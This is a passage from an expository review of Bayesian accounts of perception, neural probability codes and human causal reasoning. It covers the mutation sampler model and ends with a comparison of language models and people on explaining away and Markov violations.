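Critics accept that Bayesian models often fit behaviour but doubt that this reveals much about the brain, since people may only behave as if they followed Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the penalties for errors until a model fits, and seldom compare it with non-Bayesian alternatives. Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), complained that many such models ignore the mental processes that produce the behaviour.

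Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, explain why the objection applies even when behaviour is optimal. The best action depends only on what the animal has observed, so a brain could learn to map observations to actions without computing a posterior. Classic experiments on combining sight and touch cannot rule this out, because people have practised combining the two all their lives.

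The objection is weaker when people have had no chance to learn the answer. Koblinger and colleagues point to experiments in which people successfully combined two sources of information they had never combined before. A brain with a distribution for each source could use the same calculation for every combination, but without probabilities it would need a separate rule for each. These experiments and the monkey recordings make a purely "as if" account hard to maintain for the variable on which a decision depends. Pouget, Beck and colleagues already considered the behavioural and physiological evidence strong in *Probabilistic brains* (2013).

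The case for probabilities at every stage of perception is much weaker. Koblinger and colleagues distinguish between a task-dependent brain, which computes a posterior only for the variable it needs now, and a fully Bayesian one, which has a joint posterior over many variables. Suppose the shading on a surface suggests a bump lit from above, and the observer then learns that the light comes from below. An observer with a joint posterior over shape and lighting can immediately infer that the bump is probably a dent, which is another case of explaining away, but an observer with a posterior over shape alone cannot. Koblinger and colleagues conclude that there is not enough behavioural evidence for fully Bayesian perception. The original population code is also task-dependent by their definition, because all its layers represent the same variable.

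Some critics also argue that whole distributions are too complex for the brain to represent. Lindskog, Nyström and Gredebäck (2021), in *Can the Brain Build Probability Distributions?*, tested this by playing people hundreds of tones and recording electrical activity from the scalp. Tones that were less likely given the others produced larger responses. When the tones clustered around two pitches instead of one, the pattern of responses had two peaks. But neurons that respond less after similar tones might produce the same pattern. Such fatigue would still record the distribution, but the brain might not use that record for inference.

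Work from 2025 and 2026 has added evidence but has not settled the question. Zhou, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior*, asked people to report a remembered direction of motion several times on each trial, which gave a distribution for a single memory. The shape of that distribution, such as a longer tail on one side, matched that of a distribution decoded from brain scans on the same trial. A code that stored only a best guess would not explain this match.

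Decoded distributions need careful interpretation, however, because they also include the researcher's uncertainty. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (2026) decoded the sizes of payoffs from brain scans, and the decoded values had a correlation of about 0.17 with the actual ones. The decoded uncertainty predicted the decoder's errors with a correlation of 0.33. Because the signal is so noisy, some of that uncertainty may come from the scanner rather than the person's beliefs.

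People who take their uncertainty into account may still misjudge it. According to *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025), listeners behave as if their hearing were more precise than it is. A Bayesian with a mistaken likelihood and many other systems would behave the same way.

Cue combination also assumes that there is only one cup. If sight and touch disagree widely, the hand may be on a different cup, so the brain should estimate the probability that both signals have the same cause. *Decoding self-motion* (2026) reviews research on this problem for sight and the sense of balance. Neurons represent many of the quantities this estimate requires, including the reliability of each signal and the conflict between them, but it is still uncertain whether they combine these into a probability of a common cause.

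### Passing messages on a graph

Most of these experiments look for one probability at a time, but Duleba's claim is about a whole model with many connected variables. In *How the Brain Might Work*, Pitkow and Angelaki (2017) propose that the brain represents such a model in overlapping patterns of activity and uses it by passing messages.

In message passing, each variable in a graph communicates only with its neighbours. In the alarm network, suppose the neighbour telephones with probability 0.9 if the alarm sounds and 0.05 if it doesn't. A call then sends the alarm variable a message that favours an alarm by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18 to 1. The alarm variable combines this with its own table and sends the burglary variable a message of 16.5 to 1. That message alone raises the probability of a burglary from 0.001 to 0.016, so the burglary variable can be updated without any information about the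 neighbour.

Messages of this kind give exact posteriors on a graph without loops. If the graph has loops, a message can return to its source, which may then count the same evidence twice. Several approximate versions deal with this in different ways.

A sparse graph reduces the number of neurons needed for the same reason that it reduces the number of table entries. Pitkow and Angelaki give the example of 100 variables with ten possible values each. Representing every joint distribution would take 10¹⁰⁰ neurons, but around 50,000 would be enough if only a tenth of the pairs interact directly.

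### Recovering a graph from neural activity

Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Inference*, developed a method for recovering a whole graph and its message-passing algorithm from recordings. In the version dated 28 October 2026, the method fits four things at once:

- how the activity of the neurons encodes each latent variable
- which latent variables interact, and how strongly
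- the message function, which determines what one variable sends to another
- how sensory input reaches each variable

The researcher doesn't know in advance what the variables are or where to find them. Every neuron may take part in representing every variable.

Fitting everything at once would be impractical if every connection could have its own message function. Ten variables have 45 possible pairs, so if each function had ten coefficients, separate functions would need 450 numbers. A single shared function needs ten numbers, plus one for the strength of each connection, or 55 in total. Every connection then provides evidence about the same function. A wrong choice of variables would usually require different functions in different parts of the graph, so requiring a single function helps rule it out.

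To test the method, Vasudeva Raju and colleagues built a simulated brain, a recurrent network with 500 recorded neurons. They trained it to carry ten probabilities, one for each of ten yes-or-no variables, and to update them by an approximate method from physics. The message from variable *j* to variable *i* is

2*J* *x*ⱼ + 4*J*² (1 − 2*x*ᵢ) *x*ⱼ (1 − *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the current probabilities and *J* is the strength of the connection. The second term corrects for the influence of *i* on *j*, which would otherwise return to *i* as if it were new evidence. With *J* = 0.5, *x*ⱼ = 0.9 and *x*ᵢ = 0.8, the message is 0.9 − 0.054 = 0.846. Each variable adds up its messages and its sensory input, converts the total to a probability, and moves part of the way towards it.

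The method used the sensory input and the activity of the 500 neurons to find the correct number of variables. It also accurately recovered how the neurons encoded these variables, how the variables received input, and how their probabilities changed over time. The first estimates of the connections and the message function were wrong, although they predicted the neural activity very well. Vasudeva Raju and colleagues then removed terms from the message function one by one and kept the simplest version that still fitted. This brought the estimates of both the function and the connections close to the truth.

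Weak input kept the probabilities in too narrow a range to reveal the structure, while very strong input pushed them to extremes and masked the interactions. With only 100 short sequences, models with a graph predicted new activity much better than a general-purpose network without one. With plenty of data, the general-purpose network also fitted well, so a good fit alone does not show that a graph is there.

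### What the recordings cannot settle

Some ambiguities remain even with perfect data. Doubling every connection strength has no effect on the messages if we also halve the coefficient of *J* and divide the coefficient of *J*² by four, so both versions fit the data equally well. We can also mix the variables together without changing the predictions, if the code that links them to the neurons changes to compensate. And if neurons could represent either probabilities or their logarithms, the same activity could be multiplying probabilities or adding their logarithms.

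Vasudeva Raju and colleagues resolved most of this by assuming that the probabilities have upper and lower limits and that the message function has few terms. Both assumptions were true of the simulated brain but might not be true of a real one. In the main test, they also knew the form of the rule that converts messages into new probabilities. The connections in their graph have no direction, so the method does not yet recover the arrows of a causal model, although they expect it could be extended to do so. The model also treats the world as unchanging while evidence comes in.

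All of these results come from simulated data. The October 2026 version still describes real recordings as a future application. That would require recording many neurons over long sessions, probably with electrodes, since slower imaging methods could blur the messages. The simulated brain was trained to carry out message passing, so the test shows that the method can find such an algorithm when there is one. A natural next step would be to try the method on a network like Orhan and Ma's, which learned only from correct answers and might have no graph to find.

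### From single posteriors to whole models

Behaviour in perception experiments often matches a Bayesian model stated in advance, most convincingly when people or networks handle combinations they have not practised. The recordings from monkeys also support a state match, at least for the variable the animal is deciding about. But each code is a different interpretation map. Twenty spikes with an average preferred position of 11 cm represent a distribution with a variance of 0.8 in a population code, but only a current sample near 11 cm in a sampling code. Ujfalussy and Orbán's study is valuable because it tested several maps against each other instead of fitting one.

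There is little evidence that the parts of the model are separable in real brains. With a population code, an experimenter could change the prior by adding spikes in the right neurons, without altering how the population responds to sight or touch, but none of these studies tried this. In the simulated brain, the connection strengths are separate numbers only in the fitted description, while the network's own weights are spread over many neurons. An experimenter could push the activity along the pattern for one variable and check whether that variable's neighbours on the recovered graph respond first. Changing a single connection would be harder, because the experimenter would have to find a change to the network's weights that alters only that interaction.

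## People reasoning about cause and effect

For more than twenty years, psychologists have described causal graphs to people in words, asked them questions about the graphs and compared their answers with what the graphs imply. This method lets psychologists study whole causal graphs without recording from the brain. Many of them think human causal knowledge takes a form close to an explicit causal graph.

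Alison Gopnik and colleagues proposed an influential version of this idea in *A Theory of Causal Learning in Children* (2004). They suggested that children build causal maps, mental representations of what causes what, and that causal Bayesian networks describe how these maps work. David Danks went further in *Unifying the Mind* (2014), arguing that causal beliefs, concepts and decisions all draw on the same store of graphical models.

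### Seeing and doing

A causal graph should let people treat an event they observe differently from one that someone brings about. Gopnik and colleagues showed preschool children two puppets that moved and stopped together. An experimenter then visibly moved one of them by hand, and the other stayed still. Children concluded that the still puppet normally made the other one move, which they could not have learned just from watching the two move together. If the puppet moved by hand had been the cause, its partner should have moved too.

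In 2005, Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer taught adults about an invented disease in which a substance called pixin raises histamine and also, through another substance, raises sonin. The participants then saw data on 20 patients, half of whom had pixin. In the data, a cause always produced its effect. Someone who observes high histamine should therefore be almost certain that sonin is high. But if a doctor has raised the histamine by injection, the high level is not evidence of pixin, and the chance of high sonin should stay at 50 per cent. Davis and Rehder describe the experiment in detail in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*.

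Participants largely followed this logic. High histamine strongly affected their predictions about sonin when they had only observed it. When a doctor had caused it with an injection, it still affected their predictions slightly, although it should have had no effect. Another group learned a graph with one arrow reversed, which made histamine an indirect cause of sonin. This group correctly treated histamine as informative in both situations.

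A causal explanation can also help people with probability problems. When people estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, they often neglect how rare the disease is. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, cite an experiment in which people made this mistake less often when they were told that harmless cysts cause false positives.

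### Two common errors

Suppose that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Under the Markov condition, someone who already knows that interest rates are low should not change their prediction about the deficit when they learn about savings. But people tend to think a small deficit is more likely when savings are high, which psychologists call a Markov violation. People make the same mistake with causal chains, where one end should tell them nothing more about the other once they know the middle variable.

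The other error is weak explaining away. When people know that an effect has occurred and then learn that one of its two possible causes was present, they judge the other cause less likely, but usually not by enough. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie documented both errors in a 2014 review, and many later experiments have found them too.

The table gives typical sizes, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

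| What people judge | Correct difference | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| how much more likely one variable is when a second is present, although a known third variable separates them | 0 | 13 and 19 |
| how much less likely one cause is when the other is present, given the effect | about 18 | about 9 |

The first row comes from two experiments that Rottman and Hastie published in 2016. The second is for 48 students tested by Bob Rehder and Waldmann. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) reports the students' average difference. The students received no probabilities, so the correct figure depends on how strong they thought the causes were. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to each student's answers. With the average fitted values, the probability of one cause should fall from 78 to 60 per cent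 when the other is present.

Markov violations are better evidence of error than weak explaining away is. Weak explaining away could partly reflect a belief that the causes are weak, or that the effect often happens without them. No such belief can justify a Markov violation, as long as the person is using the graph that the experimenter described.

*Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* points out that researchers had rarely looked for these errors in people who had learned from a long series of cases. Davis and Rehder report that the errors become smaller but persist when people see such cases as well as a description of the graph. In one study, the errors disappeared when people saw only the cases.

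### Judging from a few imagined cases

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater offered a general explanation for such errors in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016). They proposed that the brain draws samples, as in the sampling code for neurons, instead of calculating probabilities. To judge how often a train is late, for example, someone might imagine several journeys and count the late ones. Such estimates would obey the laws of probability if the number of samples were unlimited, but they contain systematic errors when there are only a few.

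The errors are systematic partly because of where sampling starts. An earlier review, *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition* (Sanborn, 2015), explains that a common sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from one imagined case to a similar one. The first cases therefore depend heavily on the starting point. Statisticians usually discard them, but a person who stops early has few other cases to reason from.

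Davis and Rehder applied this idea to causal graphs in a model called the mutation sampler. It works as follows:

1. Start with a case that obviously fits the causal story, with all the variables present or all absent. Davis and Rehder call these prototypes.
2. Choose one variable at random and imagine that it has the opposite value.
3. Move to the new case if it is at least as probable as the current one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the new case's probability divided by the current one's.
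4. Count the case that results, even if it is the same as before, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a small number of cases, answer the question from the counts.

In one example of a causal chain, rain makes a road wet and a wet road slows the traffic. It rains half the time. The road is wet 80 per cent of the time when it rains and 20 per cent when it doesn't, and traffic is slow 80 per cent of the time when the road is wet and 20 per cent when it is dry. Once someone knows the road is wet, the probability of slow traffic is 80 per cent whether or not it is raining.

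Suppose a person starts by imagining rain, a wet road and slow traffic. They then consider changing the traffic to normal. That case is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 times as probable, so they would move to it one time in four. This time they stay and count the original case again. Next they consider the same scene without rain, which is also 0.25 times as probable, and they move to it. Finally, they consider changing the road to dry. That case is as probable as the current one, so they move to it and stop. Of these four cases, the two with rain and a wet road both have slow traffic, so this run's estimate of the probability of slow traffic given rain and a wet road would be 100 per cent.

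Single runs are crude, but averaging over many runs of four cases shows the bias. The table covers the cases with a wet road.

| Rain | Traffic | Exact probability | Average share of four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | slow | 0.320 | 0.402 |
| yes | normal | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| no | slow | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| no | normal | 0.020 | 0.011 |

With rain, these shares make the probability of slow traffic 0.402 ÷ 0.446, or 90 per cent. Without rain, it is 0.044 ÷ 0.055, or 80 per cent. This 10-point difference is a Markov violation. It arises because the sampler spends too much time near the case in which everything is present. The difference falls to 6 points with eight samples and to 3 with sixteen. Counting that case too often also weakens explaining away, because it makes two causes and their effect seem to occur together more often than they do.

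This procedure needs a causal graph. Comparing slow and normal traffic requires only the probability of each when the road is wet, which is listed in the graph's tables. Davis and Rehder assume that people have these local probabilities and struggle only to combine them. Their proposal is perhaps the closest of the heuristic proposals to Duleba's description of a sound model with a shortcut added.

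Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with an exact Bayesian network on data from 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. The sampler fitted better in all 19, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, the number of samples. It also fitted better in 21 of 25 conditions in which people judged whether something belonged to a category with causally related features. These results give some support to Danks's view that different kinds of thinking use the same graphs.

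Davis and Rehder also ran a more direct test. They asked 120 students to divide 50 coins among the eight possible states of a three-variable system to show how often each state should occur. Students who had learned about two independent causes of one effect put too many coins on the states with everything present or everything absent, as the sampler predicts. Students who had learned about one cause with two effects also divided their coins in a way that violated the Markov condition, but the exact network fitted their answers better than the sampler did after the penalty for the extra parameter.

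People's answers also vary widely. When Rottman and Hastie asked people to predict one effect from another, 95 per cent of the answers fell between 19 and 96 per cent. The original sampler's short random runs would produce a wide spread too, but not one with the same shape. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* adds a prior for the answer itself, which pulls estimates from small samples towards the middle. For example, if the prior adds one imaginary journey that was slow and one that was not, two slow journeys out of two would give an estimate of 75 per cent instead of 100.

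### Making the error disappear

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) used the sampler to predict when known reasoning errors will stop. A model that predicts this is more convincing than one that only fits the errors. In the economics version of the experiment, low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and each of these affects how often people change jobs.

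When all four links make their effects more likely, the prototypes are obvious. But if high savings prevent people from changing jobs, low interest rates encourage job changes by one route and discourage them by the other, so no combination of values for the four variables fits every link. Without a prototype, people should start from any combination, and the Markov violation between deficits and savings should disappear.

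Rehder asked 112 students 32 questions each. Those who learned only about positive links showed an average violation of 9.6 points. In the two versions with one negative link, the average was 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, but each of these groups had fewer than 30 students, so a small violation could have gone undetected. In an earlier study by Rehder, one cause promoted one effect and prevented another. The violations changed direction, as the sampler also predicts, because the natural starting points now had one effect present and the other absent.

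### Hidden variables and simple association

A rival explanation is that people reason correctly about a larger graph than the one the experimenter described. Suppose a cause produces each of its two effects 90 per cent of the time, unless a hidden factor blocks both, which happens in 1 per cent of cases. If the cause and one effect are present, the factor must be absent, and the other effect has a probability of 90 per cent. If the first effect is missing, the factor may be present, and the probability falls to 82 per cent. People who allow for such a factor would therefore give answers 8 points apart without making any error in reasoning.

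Davis and Rehder cite experiments by Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman in support of this account. In those experiments, people were more likely to violate the Markov condition if they thought a shared mechanism produced both effects. People also violate the condition when the variables are called only "A" and "B". Specific knowledge of economics or medicine can't explain these violations, though people could still suspect that any cause might sometimes fail.

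Rehder's experiment is harder for this account to explain. The students already knew the interest rates when they judged deficits and savings. A factor that blocks the effects of interest rates should matter equally whether savings encourage or discourage job changes, yet the violation almost disappeared when savings discouraged them.

The other rival explanation is simple association, in which people learn that the variables go together but ignore the direction of the arrows. This easily explains Markov violations, and it could also explain why they disappear, because a positive association through interest rates and a negative one through job changes might cancel out. But association alone doesn't explain why people would treat an injection differently from an observation. It also implies that when the effect is known, finding one cause should make another more likely, whereas people on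 average judge it less likely.

Averages can hide differences between people, however. Rehder (2014) found that a substantial minority ignored causal direction and committed many Markov violations. A group that mixed such people with careful reasoners could show both common errors on average, even if nobody in it used the mutation sampler. Davis and Rehder therefore fitted their model to each person separately. Across the 19 conditions, it fitted 38 to 89 per cent of people better than the exact network did, which suggests that people do not all reason in the same way.

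If people reason by sampling or by simple heuristics, time pressure should increase their errors, because they would take fewer samples or rely more on associations. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports an experiment in which it increased neither Markov violations nor failures to explain away. This counts against both accounts. The result fits the hidden-variable account better, because people who reason with a larger graph have no reason to change it when they hurry. The sampling account has predicted new patterns of error better than the others, but this result conflicts with its central idea, that the errors come from stopping sampling early.

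### The best use of limited thought

The mutation sampler is an example of resource-rational analysis, which assumes that the mind makes the best use of its limited time, memory and computing power. On this view, it can be sensible to stop sampling early. Suppose an event has a probability of 70 per cent, and someone bets on whichever outcome is more common in their samples. They will win 58 per cent of the time with one sample, 61.4 per cent with three and 63.5 per cent with five, while someone who knew the probability would win 70 per cent of the time. If the effort of each sample is worth 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, three samples are the best choice.

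Davis and Rehder defend the biased starting point in a similar way. They generated 360,000 random networks of five variables and ran the sampler for eight steps on each. Starting from a prototype gave more accurate results than starting at random in about 55 per cent of the runs. It helped in networks with many strong links but made the results worse in those with only a few. The bias is therefore reasonable only if people mostly reason about densely connected systems.

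Critics object that researchers can use resource-rational analysis to excuse any error. A researcher who finds a mistake can look for a resource limit that would make it optimal, just as a defender of Duleba's claim can appeal to heuristics. For instance, someone could explain the time-pressure result by saying that people take the same few samples however much time they have.

Rehder's data show how letting the number of samples vary can hide a wrong assumption in a model. For the groups with a negative link, Rehder also fitted a version of the sampler that wrongly started from the usual prototypes. It fitted almost as well as the version with random starts because the estimated number of samples roughly doubled, from about 16 to between 32 and 36. The extra samples removed the bias that comes from starting at those prototypes, which the students did not have.

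*How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) answered the related charge that Bayesian models are just-so stories. It complained that the critics had not tested the Bayesian framework against specific alternatives. Resource-rational models should be held to the same standard, and the mutation sampler partly meets it. Davis and Rehder compared it with versions that lacked one or more of its principles, and Rehder used it to predict the effect of a negative link. Measuring directly how many cases people consider would be a stronger check than estimating the number from their errors.

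### Language models on the same questions

These tasks are written in words, so researchers can give them to language models almost unchanged. Dettki and colleagues (2025) compared four models with Rehder and Waldmann's 48 students on judging the probabilities of two causes and their common effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead judged one cause more likely when the other was present, and they also violated independence more than the students did.

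Later models mostly resemble the first pair. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* tested 30 models and found that 27 explained away, 24 of them more than people do. Eight violated the independence of the causes by more than 5 points when they had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of these but made some models worse.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, also replaced the variable names with random strings, so that models could not rely on knowledge of economics or on having seen the original experiment. Most of the 20 or more models still explained away strongly and treated the causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed across the versions. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

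Stronger explaining away doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Suppose two independent causes are each present half the time and each produces the effect with probability 0.8. If nothing else can produce the effect, then once the effect has occurred, one cause is 45 points less likely when the other is present than when it is absent. If other factors also produce the effect half the time, the correct difference is only 12 points. Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that people gave more weight to such unmentioned factors than most models did, and the instructions did not say whether to ignore them. Some of the difference in explaining away may therefore come from people and models interpreting the question differently. Independent background factors cannot explain the students' violations of independence, so most of the models were closer to the stated graph on that measure.

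### A graph in the head or on the screen

In these experiments, the researcher chooses the graph before asking any questions, so they fairly test whether people's answers match it. The answers usually move in the direction the graph requires, but they also violate the Markov condition, so the match is only approximate. Researchers usually estimate the strengths of the links from the same answers, so a good overall fit is less informative than the pattern of violations.

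Psychologists have little evidence of a state match because they mostly record people's answers, not what happens inside them. The coin experiment comes closer because it covers every state of the system, but the coins are still a form of answer. If people do reason by sampling, a researcher would have to map a series of brain states, rather than a single one, to a probability. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* examines how graph-like structure can arise in neural models of causal judgement, which may help researchers decide what to look for in recordings.

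When an experimenter reverses one arrow or makes one link negative with a single sentence, people's judgements change roughly as the new graph implies. This is some evidence for separable parts, but Rehder kept the description of the links on the screen throughout the test, so the students may have been reading from an explicit model, like the transformers that received a table of probabilities in a header. The children with the puppets had no such description and had to work out the arrow themselves, but that experiment involved only one arrow. A child could learn which of two puppets is in charge without having a graph that covers anything else.
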